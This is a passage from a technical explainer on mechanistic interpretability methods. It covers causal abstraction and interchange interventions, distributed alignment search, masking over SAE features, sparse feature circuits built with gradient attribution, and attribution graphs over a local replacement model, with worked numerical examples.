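To show that a network uses a concept, one has to change the concept inside the network and check that the output changes in the right way. Causal abstraction is a theory of what "the right way" means, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose it as a common foundation for mechanistic interpretability. It begins with a high-level causal model, a small algorithm whose variables have names. For adding two numbers with tens digits $t_1, t_2$ and units digits $u_1, u_2$, the school method is:

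$$\text{carry} = 1 \text{ if } u_1 + u_2 \geq 10, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$\text{answer} = 10\,(t_1 + t_2 + \text{carry}) + (u_1 + u_2) \bmod 10$$

An alignment then assigns each variable its own part of the network, along with a function τ that translates the state of that part into a value of the variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm:

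$$\tau\left(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\right) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\left(\tau(x)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and $I \leftarrow i$ means setting the part $I$ to the value $i$.

Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which give part of the network the value it would have on another input. For example, the base input might be 36+59 and the source input 32+51. The base has a carry of 1, because 6+9 is 15, and the source has a carry of 0. If we give the algorithm the source's carry and change nothing else, the units digit is still 5, but the tens digit becomes 3+5+0 = 8, so the algorithm's answer changes from 95 to 85.

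Researchers overwrite the network's supposed carry features with their values from 32+51 while the model processes 36+59. If the model answers 85, the alignment passes. An answer of 95 means the swap had no effect, perhaps because the carry is somewhere else or the model doesn't use one. An answer of 83 is the sum of 32 and 51, so the features must encode much more than the carry. A source with the same carry as the base, such as 47+28, should leave the answer at 95.

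Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{network's answer after swap} = \text{algorithm's answer after swap}\right]$$

The choice of pairs affects the score. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests the carry on two kinds of pairs. Half are random, and the other half change the carry but keep the tens digits the same, as with 17+75 and 11+71. The carry is the same in about half of the random pairs, so a swap that did nothing would still score about 25%.

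### Learning where a variable is

All of this assumes an alignment between the algorithm's variables and parts of the model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls methods "what-then-where" if they start with the algorithm and then look for where the model implements it. Early methods tested one group of neurons at a time, which fails if the same neurons hold several variables at once.

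Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its inputs are 0 or 1, and its two hidden neurons are the input vector rotated by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose we align $h_1$ with p. With the base p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 1, replacing the base's p with the source's should change the output to true. Swapping $h_1$ raises it from −0.34 to 0.60, but $h_2$ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the output remains false. If we first rotate the vectors back by 20 degrees, their coordinates are p and q. We can then swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, which gives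 a sum of 1.88, so the output becomes true.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation like this from data. It multiplies the activation by an orthogonal matrix $R$, treats the first $k$ coordinates of the result as the variable, and swaps only those:

$$h' = R^{\top}\left[(I - P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\right]$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $P$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The network continues from $h'$, and the loss measures how far its output is from the algorithm's answer after the same swap. Gradient descent changes only $R$. Unlike a probe, which learns to predict the carry, DAS learns which subspace to swap so that the sum comes out as if the carry had changed. The researcher must choose $k$, but a later version, Boundless DAS (*Interpretability at Scale*, 2023), also learns the size of the subspace.

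Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. For the algorithm that first computes whether each pair is equal, accuracy on the training data in the first layer was 100% with DAS and 73% with the best alignment to the neurons themselves, without a rotation. For an algorithm that stored only the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed at around 50%, which is chance, so a rotation could not fit just any algorithm to this network.

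Another of their experiments shows that a perfect score can mislead. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found a subspace for the variable "the first word implies the second" with 100% accuracy. But a second rotation could split this subspace into one part for each word, with up to 98% accuracy. The subspace therefore held the two words themselves, and the network still had to compute the relation between them. In the equality network, the same check did not find the first object inside the subspace, which supports the claim that the subspace represented equality itself.

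### Choosing among SAE features

DAS constructs new directions for each variable. Differential binary masking instead selects features from an existing dictionary, learning an on–off switch for each one to find which hold a concept. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, used it to test whether SAEs have separate features for a city's country and its continent. If they do, replacing Toronto's country features with Tokyo's should make the model output Japan as Toronto's country but still output North America as its continent.

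The procedure works as follows:

1. Run the model on a Toronto prompt and a Tokyo prompt, take the residual stream vector at each city's name, and encode both with the SAE. This gives the feature activations $f^{b}$ for the base and $f^{s}$ for the source.
2. Give each feature $i$ a trainable number $m_i$ and mix the two activations:

$$f_i = \left(1 - \sigma(m_i / T)\right) f^{b}_i + \sigma(m_i / T)\, f^{s}_i$$

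3. Decode the mixture, put the resulting vector in Toronto's place, and let the model finish.
4. Compare the output with the required answer, which is "Japan" if the prompt asks for the country and "North America" if it asks for the continent. Adjust the numbers $m_i$ to reduce the error, leaving the model and the SAE unchanged.
5. Lower the temperature $T$ as training goes on. With $m_i = 2$, the mixture is 88% Tokyo at $T = 1$ and practically 100% at $T = 0.1$. With a negative $m_i$ it moves towards Toronto, so every switch ends up on or off.

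The features with their switches on are the proposed country features. Chaudhary and Geiger trained such masks on pairs drawn from 40 cities and tested them on other pairs. Of the four SAEs they tested, the best was one from OpenAI. At layer 1, it changed the country correctly in 95% of cases but kept the continent correct in only 51%, for an average of 73%. The other three SAEs scored between 43% and 59%. Masking the raw coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons, scored 71%, and DAS scored 94%.

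The mask switched on about 70% of the OpenAI features active at the city's name, so it replaced most of the vector instead of a small group of country features. The success of DAS shows that country and continent have separate linear subspaces, so these dictionaries failed to capture a distinction present in the model.

Some of the failure comes from poor reconstruction, though. Even without a swap, passing the vector through the SAE that scored 43% left the model with only 56% of its knowledge about these cities, compared with 95% for OpenAI's SAE. Adding the reconstruction error back, as attribution graphs do with error nodes, would give a cleaner test of the features themselves.

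### Grading SAEs against labels

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), Makelov, Lange and Nanda built a dictionary of features from labels and used it as a standard for judging SAEs. They used the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 small and labelled each prompt with the name that should come next, the repeated name, and the order of the two. The feature for "the next name is Mary" was the average activation over prompts where this was true, minus the average over all prompts. To change Mary to Anna, they subtracted the Mary feature and added the Anna feature. In more than 80% of cases, such edits had the same effect on the model's prediction as inserting real activations from a prompt that matched the edit.

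They then graded SAEs on how well their reconstructions preserved performance on the task, how few feature changes it took to edit a label, and how closely the features matched the labels. In SAEs trained only on these sentences, changing up to six features could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the next name. In SAEs trained on general web text, it often took changes to 32 or more features.

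A graph of SAE features can omit a concept that the model uses. In an attention head that used both names, the SAEs learned features for the next name but few for the repeated one, whose signal was slightly weaker. When the researchers artificially weakened the signal for the next name, more features for the repeated name appeared. They had not tuned their SAEs exhaustively, so their scores are less informative today than their method.

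Mueller and colleagues made the comparison on more tasks and larger models. The table gives their interchange accuracies (%) for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. "Answer position" is the place of the right answer in a multiple-choice science question.

| Method | Answer position | Carry | City's continent | City's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) |
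| Mask over raw coordinates | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) |
| Mask over principal components | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) |
| Mask over SAE features | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) |
| Swapping the whole vector | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) |

As expected, DAS does best, since it is the only method that builds its features for the variable in question. SAEs do worse than raw coordinates in every column, although both go through the same masking procedure. This is more damaging for SAEs than losing to DAS, because the coordinates of the stream are arbitrary and should be easy to beat.

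However, all of these variables are concepts that researchers had named in advance, where one would expect supervised methods to have the advantage. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) object in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* that relying on labels biases discovery towards concepts that are easy to annotate. They propose an unsupervised method that looks for directions that must change for the model to behave differently, and test it on refusals.

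The carry was the hardest variable in the benchmark, and in Gemma 2 2B every method performed at chance on it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a non-linear way that these methods couldn't find. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition built on the benchmark, in which entries that used non-linear functions located variables substantially better. This result seems to support the second explanation, but a more flexible method might also score higher by creating a variable that the model doesn't have.

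### The objection from flexible alignment maps

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map between the network and the algorithm can be any invertible function, then any network that solves a task fits any algorithm for that task perfectly. The proof relies on a few other assumptions, chiefly that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that every output is reachable from every layer. Under these conditions, the map can treat each combination of inputs as a separate case and send each swap to a state that happens to produce the right answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

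Their experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps. They mapped Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters onto an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task whose only variable is the order of the names. With a non-linear map, accuracy was 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear map, accuracy on the largest model rose roughly in step with the model's performance during training.

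One reply is that a map should have to work on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed. This check is useful, but an ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed the failure, because the map did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. This gives the restriction some empirical support, but it is still an assumption about how models store information, and the method can't test it by itself. The restriction also doesn't remove all risk of overfitting. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random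 networks, accuracy stayed at chance in small ones but rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

*Parasite Features* gives a more specific reason for doubt. Return to the model with the useless gender neuron, and let $g$ be its activation and $n$ the model's signal for a plural verb. Both "The man" and "The woman" are singular, so say $n = -1$ for both, with a positive $n$ producing "are". Now define new coordinates:

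$$z_1 = g, \qquad z_2 = n - 2g$$

This linear map is invertible, with $n = z_2 + 2z_1$. For "The man", $z_1 = -1$ and $z_2 = 1$. If we replace $z_1$ with the woman's value of 1, $n$ becomes 3 and the model writes "are". The interchange makes the model appear to use gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, but the map created that connection. Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. They found this one in Pythia-1B, without adding a neuron, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates.

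*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines a related problem, that interventions can push a network into states it does not normally reach. Checking for unusual states would not reliably expose a parasite, because the altered state may be one the model reaches on other inputs.

The same kind of map located the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations alone had failed. But when Sutter and colleagues plotted the two coordinates at layer 20, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by 10. For real subject–verb agreement, the two directions could align. Removing both coordinates lowered accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the ablation doesn't prove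 that the model wasn't using the coordinates. However, the researchers could also train maps that used the presence of a carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no correct method of addition would do.

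## Computing edges between features with gradients

Unlike causal abstraction, the method developed by Marks and colleagues doesn't require a proposed algorithm to start from, only some prompts and a number that measures the behaviour. It takes the features of sparse autoencoders as candidate nodes, estimates how much each one affects the number, and draws arrows between those with large enough effects. They call the result a sparse feature circuit. The first version of the paper, in 2024, covered only Pythia-70M. The 2025 ICLR version added Gemma-2-2B, which is about 30 times larger.

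### Making features part of the model

The computation usually starts with paired prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a metric m on the model's output, such as how much the output favors "are" over "is".

The next step is to attach an SAE to each component. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained 19 of them, one for the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and three for each of the six layers, covering the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The method then writes each activation vector as

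$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $\epsilon$ is the SAE error, meaning whatever the features fail to reconstruct. The two sides are exactly equal, so the rewriting doesn't change the model's output. Every feature at every token position becomes a node, and so does every error. The errors in Pythia-70M made up between 1% and 17% of the variance, depending on the component. Nobody can label an error node, but leaving it out would hide any part of the behaviour that passes through it.

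The method also treats the error as a separate node, which it holds fixed when it measures the effect of a feature in the same vector. The error is $x$ minus the reconstruction, so if it were recomputed, raising a feature would change the error by an equal and opposite amount. $x$ would then stay the same, and every feature would seem to have no effect.

### Attribution patching and integrated gradients

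Measuring exact indirect effects takes a separate run of the model for each node. On average, about 1,900 features across the 19 Pythia dictionaries are active at each token position. A seven-token sentence would therefore need around 13,000 runs, and a dataset has many sentences.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate based on the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes as the node's value changes. If the node has the value $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the other, then

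$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a} (a' - a)$$

If a feature rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and m rises by 0.4 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is 0.8. One backward pass gives the gradients for all nodes at once, so the calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many nodes there are.

The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant from $a$ to $a'$. Suppose the output is $\text{ReLU}(a - 1)$ and we move $a$ from 3 to 0. The output changes by −2, from 2 to 0. The gradient at $a = 3$ is 1, so attribution patching gives 1 × (−3) = −3. It overestimates the effect because the output stops falling once $a$ reaches 1. If we instead move $a$ from 0 to 3, the output rises by 2, but the estimate is 0 because the gradient at $a = 0$ is 0.

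Integrated gradients average the gradient along the path between the two values:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\alpha a + (1-\alpha)a'}\right)(a' - a)$$

From 3 to 0, the gradient is 1 for two thirds of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 2/3, which gives the correct change of −2. Marks and colleagues use N = 10, with α running from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Six of those ten points have a gradient of 1, so their version estimates the change as −1.8.

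When one feature moves by itself, the exact average of the gradient along the path always gives its true effect. Moving all the features of a component together saves time, and is possible because none of them depends on another, but each feature's score then depends on how the others move. Take again the neuron that computes max(0, A + B − 1), with A and B both at 1, where removing either one lowers the output by 1. If both move to 0 together, the gradient is 1 for only the first half of the path, so each gets an effect of −0.5. The scores add up to the joint change of −1, but each understates the effect of removing that feature alone.

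Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was generally accurate for features and errors, except in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where it underestimated the effects. Integrated gradients were noticeably more accurate there, so they used them for the nodes. The extra computation grows with N and with the number of components that must be processed one after another.

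### From node scores to arrows

For template sentences, where each position plays a consistent role, Marks and colleagues average each node's effect over the dataset and keep the node if the average's absolute value exceeds a threshold. A feature that pushes the model towards the wrong verb can therefore stay in the circuit, but they drop a feature that strongly helps on half of the prompts and hurts equally on the other half, because its average effect is zero.

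The arrows come from the same kind of estimate. For an upstream node u and a downstream node d, the weight is

$$w_{u \to d} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \left.\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\right|_{\text{nodes between fixed}} \cdot (u' - u)$$

Suppose u responds to plural nouns and rises by 2 between the two prompts. If each unit of u directly adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 0.8 to m, the arrow from u to d has a weight of 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. An arrow in such a circuit measures the effect of u on the metric m through d, so its weight is zero if d has no effect on m, however strongly u affects d. The nodes between u and d are held fixed, so influence through a third feature counts towards that feature's own arrows.

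The arrows are also less accurate than the node scores, because this formula uses gradients only at the original prompt. As written, it gives zero weight to every arrow into a feature that is off on that prompt, since an inactive ReLU has zero gradient. If the original prompt is "The teacher", a feature that activates only for plurals can have a large node score but no incoming arrows.

### Circuits for subject–verb agreement

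Marks and colleagues tested the method on four types of sentence, in which the verb directly follows the subject, falls inside a relative clause, or is separated from the subject by either a relative clause or a prepositional phrase. They used their own ReLU SAEs for Pythia-70M. For Gemma-2-2B, they used Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU SAEs with 16,384 features each.

About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. Explaining half of it took roughly 1,500 and 50,000 of the units treated as neurons, respectively. Removing only a few nodes from the full model destroyed its performance on the task. These scores come from sentences not used to build the circuits, and they leave out the first third of each circuit because early nodes respond to particular words that may not appear in the test sentences.

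The error nodes make these circuits look smaller than they are, because one error node is a whole vector and can carry what would otherwise take many features. Without the residual stream error nodes, the circuits could not reach high faithfulness at any size. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs lowered faithfulness less. In the 2024 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues noted that error nodes generally accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the SAEs were better, and suggested using this share to measure SAE quality.

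To see what the circuits do, they labelled small ones for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does". The circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and both contained two routes from the subject to the verb:

- Features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural feed features that promote the matching verb form.
- Other features mark the beginning and end of the relative clause, and attention uses them to bring the subject's number to the last word of the clause, where the model predicts the verb.

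Gemma also has features that track whether a noun phrase is singular or plural. One is active throughout a plural phrase but switches off on a singular phrase nested inside it. In both models, the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases shared more than 85% of their features, so the models seem to handle the two constructions similarly.

This is a plausible account of how a model could get agreement right, and human raters found the features in the Pythia circuit easier to interpret than random ones (62 against 53 on a scale of 100). But the two labelled circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21, so most of the models' preference for the right verb depends on nodes outside them. The faithfulness test also ablates nodes, not arrows, so it can show that the right features are in the circuit but not that they are connected correctly.

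### Finding behaviours automatically

Paired prompts exist only for behaviours that somebody has thought to study. When there is just one prompt, the same formulas work with $a' = 0$, so a node's score estimates the effect of switching that node off. Marks and colleagues used this version in SHIFT, a method for removing unwanted features from a classifier, and in a pipeline that finds behaviours in ordinary text and the circuits behind them.

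The pipeline begins with passages from the Pile, a large text collection, where Pythia-70M predicts the next token confidently and correctly. It drops cases where the last token and the answer have already appeared side by side earlier in the passage, because the model could be copying. Marks and colleagues represent each remaining case with a vector that describes the model's internal state, and they tried building this vector from activations, estimated effects, and gradients with respect to the model's weights. A clustering algorithm then groups cases with similar vectors, and each group becomes the dataset for one circuit, with the negative log probability of the correct token as the metric. Since the passages share no template, the method adds up each feature's effects over all positions before averaging across passages. Each feature therefore appears only once in the circuit, which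 does not show where in the text the feature acted.

This produced thousands of circuits. One cluster contained sequences to continue, such as "Step 1", "Step 2", "Step 3". Its circuit combined general features for "the next item" with narrow ones that recognise a repeated word followed by a particular number. For a list of steps, a narrow feature finds the 3 that followed the last "Step", and the general features turn it into a 4. In a cluster where the next word was "to", the circuit had two mechanisms. One responds to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "excited to", and the other to the object of a verb, as in "asked us to".

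The circuits therefore split behaviours that looked uniform from the model's outputs. Marks and colleagues call evaluating these clusters and circuits an open problem, and most of the circuits have no labels. The examples illustrate what the pipeline can find without measuring how often its findings are correct.

### When the next layer selects different features

Gradients work particularly badly for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k features with the highest encoder scores. Take an SAE with k = 2 and three features whose scores are 1.5 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.85 for C. A and B are active, and C is inactive. Suppose an intervention in the previous layer lowers B's score by 0.1 and raises C's by 0.05. C overtakes B, so B's activation drops from 0.9 to 0 and C's jumps from 0 to 0.9. A gradient taken before the intervention predicts that B falls only to 0.8 and that C stays at 0, because C was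 inactive.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens in five public pairs of TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, each pair covering two successive layers of the residual stream. Setting one active feature to zero changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations, averaged over cases. Reducing a feature by 10% instead changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

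Li's remedy, the margin graph, uses the same gradients but keeps the predicted score of every feature, active or not, and then selects the top k again. In the example, it would correctly predict 1.5 for A, 0 for B and 0.9 for C. Li compares predictions by dividing the size of the error by the size of the true change in the activations, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting no change scores 1. On one Pythia-70M pair, the median error after zeroing a feature was 0.739 for the standard method and 0.121 for the margin graph. The advantage shrank when several features were zeroed together, and with all 16 active features removed, the margin graph did slightly worse than the standard method.

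ReLU SAEs largely avoid the problem. A ReLU feature grows gradually from zero as its score becomes positive, so crossing the boundary makes little difference. On a ReLU pair that Marks released, the standard method's median error was only 0.075. The agreement circuits for Pythia-70M also use ReLU SAEs, so they should be much less affected. A JumpReLU feature does jump at its threshold, so the Gemma circuits could have a similar problem, but Li didn't test JumpReLU SAEs.

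### Why better activations gave worse predictions of the output

Li tested whether more accurate predictions of the activations also better predict what the model does, using prompts such as "The doctors near the cabinet", where the noun before the verb differs in number from the subject. For each intervention on a layer 3 feature, Li wrote the predicted layer 4 activations into the model, ran the remaining layers, and compared the resulting change in the model's preference for the correct verb with the change the intervention actually caused. The table gives the average error over 4,893 interventions, leaving out those with very small effects.

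| Layer 4 activations written back | Average error (logits) |
|---|---|
| Standard prediction, original selection kept | 0.146 |
| Standard prediction plus random new features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact activations | 0.269 |
| Margin graph, features selected again | 0.285 |

The margin graph's error was nearly twice the standard method's and larger than the error from predicting no change. The error was high even with the exact activations, so poor prediction of the activations can't be the main cause.

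The cause is the SAE error, which the test kept at its value from before the intervention. Suppose the three features have perpendicular directions and the activation vector contains 1.5 of A, 0.9 of B and 0.85 of C. The SAE reconstructs A and B, so the 0.85 of C is in the error. After the intervention, the vector contains 1.5 of A, 0.8 of B and 0.9 of C. The SAE now reconstructs A and C, so the error contains 0.8 of B instead of 0.85 of C, even though the model's activation has hardly changed.

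Adding the old error to the correct new activations gives 1.5 of A, none of B and 0.9 + 0.85 = 1.75 of C, which loses B and counts C almost twice. The standard prediction gives 1.5 of A, 0.8 of B and 0.85 of C, which is nearly right because it leaves C in the error, where it already was. In the real TopK SAEs, the features that entered and left the active set produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own, and a shift in the error, which Li's test left out, cancelled the excess.

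### What an arrow can be used for

If the question is which features an intervention would switch on or off in the next layer, the standard arrows between TopK features are unreliable. A missing arrow doesn't rule out influence, because a feature just below the cutoff may come on after a tiny change. Repeating the TopK selection is much more reliable for this purpose. Li also found that features near the cutoff explain much of what is lost when one transfers a graph between SAEs trained from different random seeds.

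The standard prediction is the better of the two at estimating how the output would change, but it is still not good. Its average error of 0.146 is more than 60% of the error from predicting no change. Both results come from one pair of SAEs and one task in a very small model, so the size of the gap may differ in other models. The explanation should apply wherever features enter and leave the selection and the SAE error compensates.

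Following a path through several layers is even riskier. Li predicted activations two layers ahead by converting the predicted features in the middle layer back into a vector and passing it on. Pooled over interventions of different strengths, the median error was 0.884 with the standard method. Even with exact activations in the middle layer, it was 0.996, hardly better than predicting no change. Carrying the whole change through the residual stream, including the part outside the features, gave an error of 0.053. A chain of arrows between named features can therefore miss most of what passes between the layers. The circuits of Marks and colleagues at least represent the missing part as error nodes, so the arrows through those nodes are worth following too, even though the nodes have no labels.

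Gradients are most useful for narrowing down very many candidate edges. For the few edges that an explanation relies on, it is better to intervene and rerun the model. In Li's test on an A100 chip, exact recomputation was also faster, taking 2.9 milliseconds for one layer and 48 interventions, compared with 10.3 milliseconds to build the margin graph and use it for the same interventions.

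## Building an attribution graph for one prompt

The arrows in a sparse feature circuit are estimates because a gradient taken at one point doesn't hold once a node's value moves away from that point. Ameisen and colleagues get exact arrows for one prompt by first replacing or freezing every part of the model that would make one feature's direct effect depend on another feature. Building the resulting attribution graph requires no paired prompt or dataset, but the graph describes only how the model handled that prompt.

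The main example is the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer research model continues with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model has to work out the acronym. The model represents capital letters with a separate marker, so "DAG" is the single token "dag", which it predicts with 99.2% probability. The graph should show how letters from three words ended up in one token.

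### The local replacement model

The procedure starts with an ordinary run of the original model on the prompt. Using the values recorded in that run, Ameisen and colleagues build a second version of the model, the local replacement model, in three steps:

1. They replace every MLP layer with the features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).
2. They freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each position takes from each earlier one, and the normalisation factors.
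3. At every layer and token position, they add a constant vector equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's reconstruction.

This version gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt. Both start with the same token embeddings and use the same attention patterns, so the first attention layer moves the same information and the first MLP layer receives the same input. If one number in that MLP layer's true output is 5.0 and the CLT reconstructs 4.2, the constant adds the missing 0.8. The next layer then also receives the same input as in the original, and so on up to the logits.

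Even a CLT with random features would produce this match, except that the constants would have to supply nearly everything.

The two models' outputs can differ as soon as anything changes, because the constants stay at their recorded values. Suppose someone weakens an earlier feature, and the original layer's output drops from 5.0 to 1.5. If the CLT's reconstruction drops only from 4.2 to 2.1, the local replacement model outputs 2.1 + 0.8 = 2.9 instead of 1.5. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, such as a straight line that touches a curve at one point. Agreement at that point doesn't show that the line and the curve have the same shape. To find out whether the two models take the same steps, researchers have to intervene on both and compare the effects.

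### Four types of node

As Ameisen and colleagues define it, the graph has these nodes:

- Output nodes are candidates for the next token. Starting with the most probable token, they add candidates until these cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. For the acronym, "dag" is enough.
- Feature nodes are CLT features that are active at a particular token position. A feature that is active at two positions gets two nodes.
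- Embedding nodes are the tokens of the prompt.
- Error nodes are the constants from the third step, one for each layer and position.

Arrows run from embeddings, features and errors to features and outputs. Error nodes are recorded constants, so no arrow leads into them and a computation can't be traced back past them. The forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes error nodes as inherently uninterpretable, unlike the sparse features.

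Inactive features have no nodes. This keeps the graph to roughly a hundred features per token out of millions, but it also omits any feature whose suppression by another feature matters. Researchers who suspect such a feature can add it by hand. To find candidates, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of similar prompts and focused on features active on at least one prompt in each pair.

### The weight of an arrow

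As with ordinary transcoders, the weight of the arrow from a feature s to a later feature t is the activation of s times a number that is fixed for the prompt. A CLT feature writes to several layers, though, so this number has to include what t receives from each of them. If s has the activation $a_s$ and the decoder vector $d_s^{\ell}$ for layer ℓ, and t has the encoder vector $e_t$, the weight is

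$$a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad \text{with} \quad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} \left(d_s^{\ell}\right)^{\top} J^{\ell}\, e_t$$

where the matrix $J^{\ell}$ combines all the routes from the position of s at layer ℓ to the position of t at its own layer $\ell_t$. A route that stays in the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, while each attention head on a route multiplies it by a fixed matrix and by the frozen attention weight.

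For example, suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 2 and writes (1, 0) to the stream at layer 1 and (0, 0.5) at layer 2. A head in layer 3 copies both vectors to the final position, scaled by an attention weight of 0.4 but otherwise unchanged. A layer 4 feature at that position, with the encoder (1, 1), reads them. Then $w$ is 0.4 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.6, and the arrow has a weight of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

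Ameisen and colleagues call $w$ a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it anywhere. Here $w$ is specific to the prompt, since the 0.4 comes from the prompt's attention pattern. Only the part of a virtual weight that goes directly through the residual stream, between features at the same position, is the same on every prompt.

A single backward pass through the frozen model is enough to compute all the arrows into t. It starts with $e_t$ and gives the vector $J^{\ell} e_t$ for every earlier layer and position. The dot products of these vectors with the decoder vectors of all earlier features then give the arrows. Each target needs its own backward pass, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues begin at the outputs and always process the most influential remaining node next, so that they can stop early.

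In the acronym graph, a layer 15 feature at the final "N" promotes tokens such as "da" and "ada". The table groups this feature's inputs in the pruned graph and shows each group's share of the total weight, using the absolute values of the weights that Ameisen and colleagues display.

| Inputs to the "say _DA_" feature | Nodes | Share of input |
|---|---|---|
| "Analytics" features | 4 | 25% |
| "Digital" features | 3 | 16% |
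| Error nodes | 5 | 14% |
| "Say D_" features | 3 | 11% |
| "Say _A" feature | 1 | 4% |
| "Group" features | 3 | 2% |
| Everything else | | 28% |

As expected of a feature that helps to write "DA", the words that begin with D and A contribute a lot, and "Group" contributes almost nothing. However, a seventh of the input is unexplained, and the third-largest single arrow comes from an error node. Surprisingly, the largest input to the "say DAG" feature, one layer later, is negative. It comes from a feature for an "n" at the start of a word and makes up 15% of the total, but the "say DAG" feature still became active.

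### Influence through every path

An early feature can matter a great deal without having a strong arrow to the output, because it can act through other features. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every weight and divide each node's inputs by their sum, so that they add up to 1. They put the results in a matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the values along it. $A^2$ contains the total strength of all two-arrow paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ that of all three-arrow paths, and so on. Adding up all lengths gives the influence matrix:

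$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Arrows only lead forwards, so no path can go on forever, and the sum ends after finitely many terms.

Take a small graph with a token T, an error node E, two features F1 and F2, and one output:

| Arrow | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| T → F1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| E → F1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| F1 → F2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| T → F2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| F2 → output | 3 | 0.75 |
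| F1 → output | 1 | 0.25 |

Three paths lead from the token to the output:

- T → F2 → output: 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375
- T → F1 → output: 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875
- T → F1 → F2 → output: 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.28125

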